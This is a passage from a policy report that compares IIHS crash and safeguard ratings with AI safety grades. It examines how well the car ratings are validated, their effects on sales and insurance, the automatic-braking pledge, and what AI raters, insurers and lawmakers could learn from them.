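This is a large effect, and the controls barely changed it. But deaths fell consistently with each better grade only under the driver-only version of the rating. Under the published rating, which buyers see, drivers of marginal cars died slightly less often than drivers of acceptable ones. That may be chance, since those two grades had only 78 deaths in total.

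Validation can also show which parts of a rating predict harm. The best predictors of death were how well the car's structure held up and how hard the crash hit the driver's torso, while the head and neck score didn't predict it. A rater with results like these could base its weights on evidence. IIHS has not shown that it did so for the safeguard demerits.

The frontal tests have weaker support. Farmer's *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) examined the original one, the moderate overlap test. In head-on crashes between a good-rated and a poor-rated vehicle of the same type, the driver of the good-rated vehicle had 74 percent lower odds of dying. Across all crashes between such pairs, the odds were 34 percent lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

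In *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, Teoh and Monfort (2023) found that death risk was 12 percent lower for cars rated good on the small overlap test and 11 percent lower for those rated acceptable. A buyer who paid extra for a good rating rather than an acceptable one on this test probably got very little added protection.

### How many lives the program saved

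For the 30th anniversary of its crash ratings, IIHS estimated their total effect. Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, put it at 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024. They asked how many more people would have died if the share of cars rated good had stayed where it was when each test began:

Lives saved in a year = D × E × (S_now − S_start) / (1 − E × S_now)

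*D* is the number of deaths that year in the relevant kind of crash, *E* is how much lower the death rate is in good-rated cars, and *S* is the share of rated cars on the road with a good rating. Suppose 1,000 people died in side crashes, the death rate was half as high in good-rated cars, and the share of those cars had risen from 20 to 80 percent. The formula gives 500 lives saved.

The original frontal test accounts for 24,920 of the lives saved and the side test for 18,224. The other three tests together add about 5,200. More than half of the people saved were not wearing seat belts.

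The total assumes that good-rated cars protect people better and that, without IIHS, carmakers would not have increased the share of good cars at all. The side-crash study supports the first claim, but the second needs separate evidence. Schumacher and colleagues give reasons to credit IIHS, one of which is that about 90 percent of rated vehicles were already good in its side test by the time the government added its own side test against a pole. They also limited the analysis to cars with certain airbags and stability control, to avoid counting the effects of those features. But some improvement would surely have happened anyway, so the formula probably overstates IIHS's contribution.

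The estimate may be too low for other reasons. It leaves out improvements to unrated cars, and it excludes the effect of the airbags that IIHS's side test probably helped to spread.

Schumacher and colleagues value the lives saved at $538 billion, nearly 900 times the $600 million that insurers have given IIHS and its sister institute. That ratio shows how little the ratings cost to run, but it doesn't reflect the full cost of the added safety because it leaves out what carmakers and buyers spent on stronger cars.

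### Safer cars or safer drivers

Careful drivers may be more likely to choose cars with good ratings. Those cars would then be involved in fewer deaths even if they protected people no better than other cars.

Liu, Ranjan and Shiller (2020), in *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?*, found a way to separate the effect of the car from the effect of its driver. Buyers see a grade or a badge, but the crash measurements behind it are in technical reports that few people read. If two cars have almost the same measurements and only one has a badge, a difference in deaths probably comes from the drivers. They estimated that drivers of cars with an IIHS Top Safety Pick badge had habits that made them about 22 percent less likely to die. In separate data, badged cars were 7 percent less likely to be in a crash of any kind.

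A rough calculation shows whether careful habits could explain these results. If those habits cut deaths per car by 22 percent and crashes by 7 percent, they cut deaths per crash by about 16 percent. Removing that from the side-crash result would still leave drivers of cars rated good about 64 percent less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. Removing it from the small overlap result would leave no difference. The correction is crude, because a badge isn't the same as a good grade on one test, and both IIHS studies already allow for age and sex. Still, of the two findings, only the side-crash one looks solid.

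The lives-saved estimate is more vulnerable to bias because it doesn't adjust for age, sex or vehicle weight. Schumacher and colleagues note that their effects are mostly close to those in the earlier, better-controlled studies. But for the original frontal test, the effect among belted people was only 19 percent per registered car, and a difference in habits as large as the one Liu and colleagues found could explain all of it.

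Teoh and Lund also report that people in cars with good side ratings died less often in other kinds of crash. They take this as a sign that a stronger structure helps in all kinds of crash. That's reasonable, but the same pattern would appear if safer drivers tended to choose these cars.

Liu and colleagues, who work at universities, nevertheless found that the crash measurements predicted deaths after allowing for the badge. After accounting for those measurements, they found no evidence that newer designs were safer than older ones. So the front and side tests seem to capture most of what carmakers improved. This is good news about the tests, but it also suggests that carmakers did little to improve crash safety in ways the tests didn't measure.

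The evidence is less favorable for the features that prevent crashes. Among models from 2014 to 2019, better crash ratings were associated with a lower risk of death, but a "superior" IIHS rating for automatic braking was associated with more involvement in fatal crashes. The cars and their drivers differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that better automatic braking causes deaths. But IIHS tested braking at no more than 25 mph in those years, and a test at that speed could predict minor crashes well while being a poor predictor of deaths.

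### No such evidence for safeguard grades

Nobody seems to have published a study that links the IIHS safeguard grades to crashes, or to how closely drivers watch the road. Such a study would be hard to do because IIHS graded only 14 systems. It rated none good and one acceptable, which Toyota had offered on a small number of Lexus sedans. Crash records also don't usually show whether the automation was on, and many of the cars now run different software.

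Partial automation itself has also not been shown to reduce crashes, so a good safeguard has no demonstrated safety benefit to protect. The doubts about Nissan's ProPILOT Assist apply to other brands too. Cicchino found no significant change in lane-departure crashes for BMWs with partial automation, on fast or slow roads. In BMW insurance data, claims for damage to other people's property were 25 percent lower for cars with adaptive cruise control and 13 percent lower for cars with emergency braking alone, but there was no further drop when lane centering was added. Even the cruise control result is doubtful, because BMWs with adaptive cruise control also had better emergency braking. A study of General Motors' Super Cruise found no meaningful difference in crash risk either.

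If partial automation prevents few crashes, a safeguard can at most remove the danger the automation adds. Whether today's safeguards do even that depends on how drivers respond to them, and two small studies suggest that drivers adapt.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes both. In one, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At that time, Autopilot detected attention only by the force of the driver's hands on the wheel. Over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers set off 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. About half came when a driver had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough.

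The drivers usually responded within about three seconds, often by nudging the wheel, and only 72 warnings escalated. From the first week to the fourth, first warnings per mile rose by 26 percent while escalations fell by 64 percent. The drivers had learned how to keep warnings from escalating, but they looked away, took both hands off the wheel and did other things more often around the time of each warning. A rater who looked only at escalations would have wrongly concluded that they were paying more attention.

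The other study followed 29 people in Volvos, also for a month each. They ate, groomed themselves or used their phones more often with the automation on than off. Volvo updated the cars' attention reminders partway through the research, and the group that drove after the update was distracted more than 30 percent of the time. That doesn't show the new reminders failed, because by then the researchers had started recruiting people who drove more on highways.

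These results matter for the safeguard rating because its reminder test uses a driver who ignores every alert. The Tesla drivers usually responded to the alert, and some then went back to whatever was distracting them. IIHS could add a trial in which the tester keeps looking down but nudges the wheel at each warning, and measure how long the system allows this. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes should be harder to get around than a sensor in the wheel. That is a good argument for the rating's emphasis on driver monitoring, but it is not a measured result. The evidence for cooperative steering is a survey of what drivers say they would do.

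### What the Texas study measured

*AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, May 2026) seems to contradict IIHS. It found that driver assistance reduced accidents by 11 to 14 percent, based on police reports and registrations for every vehicle registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018.

Maheshri and colleagues' method deals well with the problem of careful buyers. Carmakers usually add new features to expensive versions of a model first. The top version of the Acura MDX, for instance, got driver assistance in the 2015 model year and the middle version in 2018, while the basic version didn't get it in those years. The researchers could therefore compare versions of the same car before and after the change. The comparison fails only if different kinds of people began buying the top version when the features arrived, and the researchers found no sign of that.

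| Type of accident | Change with driver assistance |
|---|---|
| Single-vehicle, all | 14% fewer |
| Multivehicle, all | 11% fewer |
| Single-vehicle, fatal | About a third fewer |
| Multivehicle, fatal | No clear change (between 22% fewer and 28% more) |

But "driver assistance" here means automatic emergency braking, adaptive cruise control, lane departure warning and blind-spot features. Most of these step in only when something is going wrong. IIHS and the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) agree that such features work. PARTS found up to 60 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes in vehicles with automatic emergency braking. The study's list doesn't include lane centering, which combines with adaptive cruise control to make partial automation. The study also treats the features as one package, so it can't show what cruise control contributed.

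The Texas study also did not measure safeguards, because it counted a car as equipped whether the car monitored its driver closely or not at all. The result is good evidence for emergency braking and warnings as a group, but it does not change the IIHS position on partial automation.

People could make the same mistake with AI products. If a company gives its model more freedom to act while also adding a filter that blocks dangerous answers, harm might fall because of the filter. The company could then present the fall as evidence that the extra freedom is safe.

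### What a few grades leave out

Even a rating that predicts harm loses information when the rater turns its measurements into four grades. The side-crash test, for example, measures how far the pillar between the doors ends up from the center of the driver's seat. Two cars could differ by a millimeter on a measurement like this and get different scores, while two others could differ by several centimeters and get the same score. A 2019 analysis by Teoh and Arbelaez, which Mueller summarizes in a paper on side crash tests, found that the risk of death depended on the level of each measurement, not just on whether the car had reached a threshold.

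Carmakers appear to design with the rating thresholds in mind. Liu and colleagues plotted side-crash measurements for 2005 and 2015 models. Results for the pillar and the dummy's ribs clustered just on the passing side of a threshold, and by 2015 the clusters had moved toward the threshold for the best score.

Coarse grades can be useful because they give a carmaker just short of a good grade a strong incentive to make a small improvement, which a continuous score would reward less. But a carmaker that has already passed gains nothing by improving further. A rater that sets the threshold too low wastes this incentive, and one that sets it too high may lead companies to give up.

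To see which effect is larger, Liu and colleagues combined the crash measurements into a single estimate of each car's risk of killing its driver. They then simulated which cars Americans would have bought from 2013 to 2017 if they had seen that estimate. In the simulation, deaths fell by 7.4 percent, or about 1,850 a year.

The simulation optimistically assumes that buyers would understand the number and use it as readily as a badge. It also assumes that the cars themselves wouldn't change. Liu and colleagues couldn't predict how much carmakers would invest under the new system, though they argue that investment would have to fall a lot to cancel the gain. The figure of 1,850 is therefore uncertain, but a grade does lose information, and a rater can keep most of it by publishing the number next to the grade.

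AI grades can be even coarser. On the MLCommons scale for its jailbreak test, "Very Good" covers chatbots that break the rules in 0.1 to 7.7 percent of replies, so one chatbot could fail 77 times as often as another with the same grade. Gray Swan publishes failure rates, which are harder to read but would let a buyer see that difference.

### Checking AI grades against incidents

No study appears to relate AI developers' grades, or their products' safeguard scores, to recorded harm. The closest is Hsu and Arnesen's comparison of safety tests with real use, which didn't count injuries or losses.

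Car researchers have had decades to build up what such a study needs. AI researchers in 2026 have only parts of it.

| What the study needs | Cars | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount and kind of use | Registrations, odometer readings, road types | Developers have detailed records but publish little |
| Records of harm | A federal census of fatal crashes, plus police reports | News-based collections, lawsuits, and some reports by companies |
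| Which version was involved | The vehicle identification number | Often unknown to the person harmed |
| A common definition of harm | A death, or a crash that someone must report to police | None that covers all developers |

Volunteers maintain a public AI Incident Database, but it relies heavily on news reports, so a famous company's failures are more likely to be included. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. The state will publish only anonymized totals, starting in 2027, so a researcher couldn't match an incident to a company's grade.

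Incident records without usage figures can mislead badly. *Factors associated with mortality in rear-seated adult passengers* looked at people in the back seat in fatal crashes where the car was hit on their side. Among those in cars with side ratings, 58 percent died in good-rated cars and 55 percent in poor-rated ones. The sample was small, with 172 passengers in rated cars. Because the data covered only fatal crashes, they also left out any crash that everyone survived because the car was good. An AI incident list has the same gap, since it leaves out the conversations in which a safeguard worked.

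Companies would also have to report the same things. Driverless taxis show how much this matters, because US rules require their operators to report even trivial bumps. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports one by one and judged that only 22 percent described a crash that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to police. When only those crashes were counted, Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers in the same areas. A raw count would have made them look far worse. Teoh and colleagues warn that reading every report by hand won't be possible for much longer.

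With AI, the bias could run against the best companies. A developer that monitors its products closely will find more incidents, and one that is open about them will publish more. Both habits also earn marks in a disclosure-based rating, so a simple comparison might show that better grades go with more harm. To prevent this, someone outside the companies should classify the incidents by written rules, without knowing which company each came from.

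The definition of harm should separate minor from serious cases. Lie and Tingvall found that Euro NCAP's crash ratings predicted severe and fatal injuries but not minor ones, according to the review in *Relationship between Vehicle Safety Ratings and Drivers' Injury Severity*. An AI rating could easily do the reverse and predict rude or mistaken answers but not the rare conversation that ends in a death.

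The researcher should count only incidents that happen after the rater sets the grade. The AI Safety Index already uses news reports and lawsuits as evidence. If the same lawsuit lowered a company's grade and then counted as harm, the grade and the harm count would tend to match even if the grade couldn't predict harm.

Comparing companies would provide weak evidence even with perfect records. Teoh and Lund had 72 groups of vehicles and 357 driver deaths. The AI Safety Index grades only nine companies, which differ in so many ways that a pattern could have many explanations. Comparing products is more promising. If people used two chatbots equally and one caused half as much serious harm as the other, a researcher would need about 70 incidents in total to have a good chance of detecting the difference. To detect a difference as small as the 12 percent in the small overlap study, the researcher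 would need about 1,900.

A researcher could apply the Texas method by following one chatbot through an update that changed its safeguard score and comparing the rate of harm before and after, while the users stayed mostly the same. Developers can run a better test because they often release changes gradually. Carmakers can't easily assign cars to drivers at random, but a chatbot company could give a new safeguard to a random half of its users first. Any difference in harm between the halves would then be due to the safeguard and not to the users.

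PARTS matches police crash reports with carmakers' records of which vehicles have which equipment. AI developers could give a similar body their usage figures and version histories to match with complaints, medical reports or court cases. Until such a body exists, raters could follow the example of IIHS's *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines*, which presents real-world death rates as a companion to the crash ratings. It includes models with too few cars on the road only in the rate for their class.

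None of this would validate a grade for preventing a biological attack, because there should never be enough attacks for a statistical comparison. A rater could check such a grade only against intermediate measures, such as how often the company's monitoring catches testers who pose as attackers. Measurements of a crash dummy's ribs are a similar intermediate measure for cars, and it took data on real deaths to show which of the dummy's measurements mattered.

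## Do buyers, insurers and regulators act on ratings?

Even an accurate grade prevents no harm if nobody changes what they buy, insure or allow because of it. Companies also have little reason to earn a better grade if a bad one has no consequences for them. There is decent evidence that safety awards increase car sales, and an IIHS braking test set the standard for a pledge that 20 carmakers kept. There is much less evidence for AI, partly because most of the laws and insurance products that could use a grade are new.

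### What a safety award does for sales

IIHS gives its best-performing cars one of two awards, Top Safety Pick or the stricter Top Safety Pick+. It is hard to tell whether an award itself sells cars, since a car that wins one may also be better made. Duong and Scott (2025) got around this in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?* by using changes in the award's requirements. For example, one of the eight tests didn't count toward a Top Safety Pick in 2018, but in 2019 a car needed at least an acceptable rating in it. So one car could win the award in 2018 and another with the same test results could miss it in 2019.

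The researchers compared new-car registrations across Texas cities from 2014 to 2019, holding constant each car's rating in all eight tests. Winning the award increased demand for a model by about 11 percent. Whether a car would have won under the rules of earlier years had no clear effect on its current sales. This is consistent with the award itself increasing demand, rather than some hidden quality of the winning cars, although the check was imprecise.

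Part of the 11 percent increase in sales comes from dealers and carmakers advertising their awards, but the source of the increase hardly matters to the carmaker. If a model would otherwise sell 100,000 cars a year at $30,000 each, an extra 11 percent is worth $330 million in annual revenue, some of which could pay for a stronger structure. The gain would be smaller if most of the carmaker's competitors also had the award.

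Another part of the paper is unreliable. It reports that the award reduces the risk of death by 160 percent, but a risk can't fall by more than 100 percent. The sales estimate comes from a separate analysis, so it doesn't depend on this figure.

The error does affect the paper's estimate of what would happen if safety ratings took a car's weight into account. Heavier cars protect their own occupants better but are more dangerous to everyone else. Duong and Scott argue that a rating that rewarded weight would lead buyers to choose ever heavier cars. The size of the effect is uncertain, but the argument is reasonable. AI raters could face the same problem, because a business buying an AI agent will care more about its own data than about strangers the agent might harm. A rater should therefore grade those two risks separately.

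### A rating that doesn't count toward the award

The safeguard rating doesn't benefit from the award's effect on sales. In March, IIHS (2026) listed the requirements for this year's awards, which cover three crash tests, headlights and automatic braking, but not partial automation. A carmaker could therefore earn a better safeguard grade by improving its driver monitoring without getting any closer to an award.

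The IIHS safeguard rating has gone almost three years without a second round or a place in the institute's awards. This probably makes carmakers less interested in it, though it's hard to say by how much. Carmakers sometimes prepare for a test before it counts toward an award. When IIHS tested how well 85 models from the 2025 model year brake for other vehicles, more than 70 percent were rated acceptable or good, a year before Top Safety Pick+ required it. But IIHS had often added new tests to its awards, so carmakers had reason to expect that this one would count. With the safeguard rating, a carmaker could reasonably decide to wait.

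IIHS could fix this by refusing its top award to any car whose partial automation gets a poor safeguard grade, which would not penalize cars that have no partial automation. In the first round, this rule would have applied to 11 of the 14 systems. Euro NCAP's 2026 rules already include a milder link between its two ratings.

Buyers may also learn about safeguards from Consumer Reports, a US nonprofit that tests products and publishes overall scores for cars. In January 2022, IIHS reported that Consumer Reports would start giving points for partial automation, but only to systems with adequate driver monitoring. Consumer Reports also planned to factor in the IIHS safeguard ratings once they were available. The rule is sensible because a carmaker gets no credit for the convenience of partial automation unless it includes the safeguard. Nobody seems to have measured whether the rule affects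 sales. Any score that uses the IIHS grades now relies on tests of old software.

### Companies and governments that buy AI

AI buyers have no well-known award to look for. No government or large company seems to have published a purchasing rule requiring a particular grade from an AI rater. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* suggested the index is more useful for comparing how vendors govern themselves than for ranking products. A purchasing department could use the index as one item on a longer checklist.

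Grades may matter less to buyers of the most capable models because they have few companies to choose from. The think tank CSIS reports in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that even large customers often accept liability terms from AI developers that they would refuse from other vendors, because the practical alternative is to do without frontier AI. OpenAI's standard business terms, for instance, limit its liability to a customer to the amount the customer paid over the previous 12 months. A customer that can't negotiate those terms is unlikely to get a developer to change its safety practices.

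Buyers have more power over smaller vendors. Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that insurance already helps these vendors win customers. In late 2023, Microsoft promised to cover customers of its Copilot tools against copyright claims, and companies including OpenAI and Adobe made similar promises within months. Smaller vendors bought insurance to make their own promises credible. If a vendor needs insurance to win a contract and the insurer requires certain safeguards, the buyer is indirectly requiring those safeguards.

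Dattani and Kvist founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells such insurance, and Trout consulted for it, so they have a commercial interest in this argument. CSIS supports part of the argument, noting that businesses in many industries routinely refuse to work with suppliers that can't prove they are insured. But neither source gives figures on how many AI contracts require insurance. The copyright promises also committed vendors to pay for harm but didn't require anyone to test the products.

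### Car insurers have claims data

Insurers fund IIHS, but they have more direct evidence than its grades for setting premiums. The Highway Loss Data Institute's figures show what each model has cost in claims, so an insurer doesn't have to estimate that from a crash test. A grade would be most useful for a new design that has no claims record yet.

There seems to be no published example of an insurer offering a discount for a good safeguard grade. The BMW claims data, which showed no added benefit from lane centering, give insurers little reason to offer one.

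Car insurers have influenced safety mainly by paying for research and ratings. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives a reason for them to do this. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbors but gets nothing for it, whereas an insurer that covers the whole street saves money on all the houses. Similarly, insurers that together cover most cars gain from almost any improvement in car design, even if they don't tie premiums to ratings.

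### Insurers are preparing to exclude AI

Most business insurance policies predate the spread of generative AI, and people generally assume they cover losses from it. According to CSIS, that may soon change. More than 60 US property and casualty insurers have filed to exclude AI-related losses from future policies. The news site The Information reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of large insurers' requests.

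Some of the proposed exclusions are very broad. W.R. Berkley, a US insurer, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A customer could then lose coverage if someone suing it alleged that AI was used, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

It is too early to say how many businesses will lose coverage. AIG has permission to exclude generative AI but says it has no current plans to do so. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the worries about AI insurance will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, partly because insurers are already paying some AI claims under existing policies. CSIS is more pessimistic. Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes IVOs, funded its research, and the CSIS report recommends that governments license IVOs.

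A blanket exclusion would make safety grades useless for insurance. The insurer wouldn't cover the excluded risk for any company, however good its safeguards, so a good grade couldn't lower the premium.

A few insurers do offer AI coverage, and CSIS describes several of their products:

| Insurer | What the policy covers | Main limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI system that performs worse than an agreed level | The insurer and customer agree on the measure in advance |
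| Armilla AI | Poor performance, false output and regulatory violations | Up to $25 million per customer |
| AIUC | Losses from AI agents | Up to $50 million per customer, with certification required |
| AXA XL | Data poisoning and some legal violations | Only for companies that develop or deploy their own models |

These amounts are small compared with the largest claims. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, 30 times the maximum coverage that AIUC offers. OpenAI has reportedly obtained up to $300 million of coverage for AI risks.

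### Certificates tied to coverage

AIUC's policy is the closest AI equivalent of a grade that affects insurance. To get coverage, a company needs certification against AIUC-1, a standard for the safety and reliability of AI agents, and outside evaluators test its product every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice software, became a named policyholder in February 2026. Quarterly tests are an advantage because AI products change often.

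But AIUC gains when more companies adopt its standard, and it also sells the insurance that requires that standard. Weil's point about insurers that pay for their own mistakes applies here, so a buyer should ask how much of each loss AIUC would bear. There don't seem to be any published figures showing that certified products lead to fewer claims. A buyer also can't use a pass-or-fail certificate to compare two products that both passed.

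Munich Re ties payment to a test more directly. It agrees on a target with the customer, such as a maximum error rate, and pays if the system misses it. CSIS gives the example of an AI tool for screening mortgages, which Munich Re evaluated itself before insuring. Because the insured event is a measurable failure, Munich Re can estimate the risk by testing the tool and doesn't need a long history of claims. This works well when errors are easy to count. It would be much harder to use for a chatbot that mishandles a crisis, because the main harm happens to a person outside the test and may come to light months later.

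### Why insurers can't yet reward a good grade

Before offering a discount for a good grade, an insurer would want to know that companies with good grades have fewer or cheaper claims. It can only learn this by insuring many companies with different grades. But companies have little reason to pay for a grade until it gets them a discount. Excluding AI from coverage makes the problem worse, because the insurer then collects no data on AI claims.

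An insurer would need data on a fairly large number of companies to tell whether certification reduces claims. If certification cut the share of companies making a claim each year from 10 percent to 5 percent, the insurer would need about 435 certified and 435 uncertified companies to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference within a year. If it cut the share from 2 percent to 1 percent, the insurer would need about 2,300 in each group. The insurer would also have to make sure that the certified companies weren't already more careful before certification.

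The size of claims is even harder to predict. The AI losses that CSIS lists range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. One huge claim could outweigh thousands of small ones. By the time an insurer had enough data, its customers would probably be using different models.

Insurers also need a standard that covers how a customer uses AI. If a hospital uses Anthropic's model to summarize patient records, its insurer can learn almost nothing from Anthropic's C+ in the AI Safety Index about whether a doctor checks the summaries. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in 2025 and found that insurers often didn't know whether their customers were using AI at all.

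Like Weil, Trout thinks insurers can manage without a record of past losses. They can test AI systems cheaply, which they couldn't do with early nuclear plants. Even so, nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right. A government report at the time had estimated one per 20,000 years.

Trout also argues that rough prices are better than none. Premiums based only on a company's size, industry and use of AI would still discourage companies from taking too much risk. This is a good argument for insuring AI, but it adds little to the case for ratings because, as Trout acknowledges, such premiums don't reflect a company's precautions. A company with a good grade would pay as much as a similar one with a bad grade.

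The cyber insurance market grew without solving this problem. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose research CSIS summarizes, found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage, while their security requirements remained shallow and poorly enforced. Trout replies that insurers have improved recently. Many now scan customers' systems continuously and require basic protections such as multi-factor authentication. Both accounts could be right, since the market took about 20 years to mature.

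An AI insurer could start by requiring a certificate on expert judgment alone, then check whether it predicts claims. Shared data would speed this up. CSIS recommends a national database of AI incidents with identifying details removed, modeled on the one US pilots use to report near misses. That would help insurers estimate how often AI fails, but not whether products with better grades fail less. The database should therefore also record any grade or certificate the product had at the time of the incident. Including it wouldn't reveal the company if enough products shared each grade.

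### How a braking test became an industry pledge

In 2016, IIHS and NHTSA persuaded 20 carmakers to pledge to put automatic emergency braking on nearly all their US vehicles. They had until 2023 for vehicles up to 8,500 pounds and until 2026 for those up to 10,000 pounds. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reported on December 2 that the carmakers had met the second target.

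The pledge used an existing IIHS rating as its standard. In tests at 12 and 25 mph, a system had to slow the car by at least 10 mph in one test or at least 5 mph in both. IIHS required the same performance for an "advanced" rating, one step below the top. Carmakers already knew how to run these tests, and IIHS and NHTSA didn't have to negotiate a new standard.

The companies also had to report their progress every year, which was useful because it exposed slow progress. Consumer Reports' *Two more automakers cross finish line* reported that five of the 20 were still putting the technology on fewer than three-quarters of their vehicles. Some then moved quickly, such as Stellantis, the maker of Jeep and Ram vehicles, which went from 43 percent to more than 95 percent in a year, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022). IIHS's *Automakers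 fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) reported that all 20 companies had met the first target by December 2023.

Automatic braking was already spreading, so the pledge doesn't account for all of this. But it probably sped up adoption by the slower companies, given Stellantis's jump just before the deadline. The targets were also easier to meet than they sound. The second had no separate requirement for heavier vehicles, so a company could meet it while leaving many of its largest pickups and vans without the technology.

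The federal rule that followed, issued by the US Department of Transportation in 2024, is much stricter. It requires cars to avoid hitting other vehicles at up to 62 mph, when a car has about six times as much kinetic energy as at 25 mph, and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. Carmakers had until September 2029 to comply. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* proposed moving the deadline to 2031, 15 years after the pledge.

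NHTSA attributed the delay to technology that "has not progressed as much as expected". But IIHS reports fast progress, with more than 77 percent of the 2026 models it has tested rated acceptable or good. The tests may explain the difference, because the IIHS test goes up to only 43 mph, while NHTSA found that current systems had trouble at high speeds and in low light. Carmakers may have improved their systems mainly at the speeds IIHS tests. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

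The rating therefore contributed most clearly to the pledge. By 2024, almost every new car had some form of automatic braking, which probably made it easier to require a better version. The pledge may also have reduced the pressure to write a rule sooner.

### Outside grades in AI law

None of the main AI laws seems to give a private rater's grade any legal effect. Developers of general-purpose models can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The code calls for outside evaluation in some cases but doesn't require a minimum grade. The AI Safety Index counts participation in the code as one of its indicators, so participating can affect a company's grade.

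California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to hire any. The original version of New York's RAISE Act would have required an annual independent audit and would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers removed both provisions in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act is close to California's law, although New York's regulator may add reporting requirements later.

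Illinois is the exception on audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the governor signed a law on July 6 requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted documents.

The Illinois audit is still very different from a grade. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the audit checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. A company could pass by following a weak framework, and the median framework scored only 18 percent in SaferAI's study. DLA Piper (2026) also points out that no state agency has an explicit right to see the unredacted audit report.

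Illinois could make the audits more useful by also asking auditors to compare the company's framework with the best existing ones. SaferAI's published criteria would be a reasonable place to start. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a low score should have consequences, but even just publishing the comparison would make it harder for a company to present a clean audit of a weak framework as proof of safety.

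Congress is considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 4, 2026) describes three proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model. These proposals would give legal force to evaluations under a government system, but not necessarily to grades from the Future of Life Institute or MLCommons. Private raters could still influence the law if the regulator used their tests, as the braking pledge used one from IIHS.

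### What AI companies did after the grades

Some AI companies now answer the AI Safety Index survey, which is the best evidence that they respond to ratings, apart from the new disclosures companies made for the 2024 transparency index. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies answered the survey for the first time in December 2025. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, said the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies and that their participation "shows that they care" (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*).

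The grades probably caused companies to answer the survey, since they had no other obvious reason to fill it in. But answering takes little effort and earns credit in the index. Participation hasn't grown either, with five of eight companies answering in 2025 and five of nine in 2026. Tegmark's claim about internal discussions is harder to assess, because he heads the organization that publishes the index and there is no public record of those discussions.

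It is less clear that the grades led to better safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks before the 2026 edition, and notes that legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching. These companies would have needed a framework under California's law even if nobody had graded them. The grades may have influenced some of the details, but the law is a simpler explanation for the timing.

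Companies' grades mostly didn't improve between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, so it's hard to credit the index with an overall improvement. Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta got a better grade, rising from a D to a D+. OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek got worse grades, and the other three stayed the same. These changes don't prove that safety declined, because the institute added two indicators and OpenAI missed its previous grade by only 0.02 points.

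Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped promises to pause development on their own if their models approached certain danger levels, and some of them cited competitors. The Future of Life Institute also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have partly replaced these promises with support for having the option to slow down or pause, but only if well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify.

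A company might lose a great deal by pausing alone and would gain little from the index in return. Anthropic weakened its promise in February 2026 and still finished first in July with the same C+ as before. It might have received a better grade if it had kept the promise, but there is no evidence that a better grade would have brought it more customers, cheaper insurance or easier treatment by regulators. By contrast, a carmaker that wins an IIHS award can expect to sell more cars.

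Companies can also reject a grade. Mistral, which finished last, told Axios that the index penalizes companies whose models anyone can download, because their customers add their own safety controls. That is a fair point about product safeguards, but it doesn't explain an F for governance. Axios also noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns, which a company could cite as a reason to ignore a bad grade.

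The institute could test its own influence much as Duong and Scott did. Before its next edition, it could list 20 practices that no law requires, randomly choose ten to count toward the grade, and tell the companies which ten. If the companies then improved more on those ten than on the others, the grade would be the likely reason. With nine companies, the test would detect only a fairly large effect, and it would work best for practices that outsiders can check, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy.
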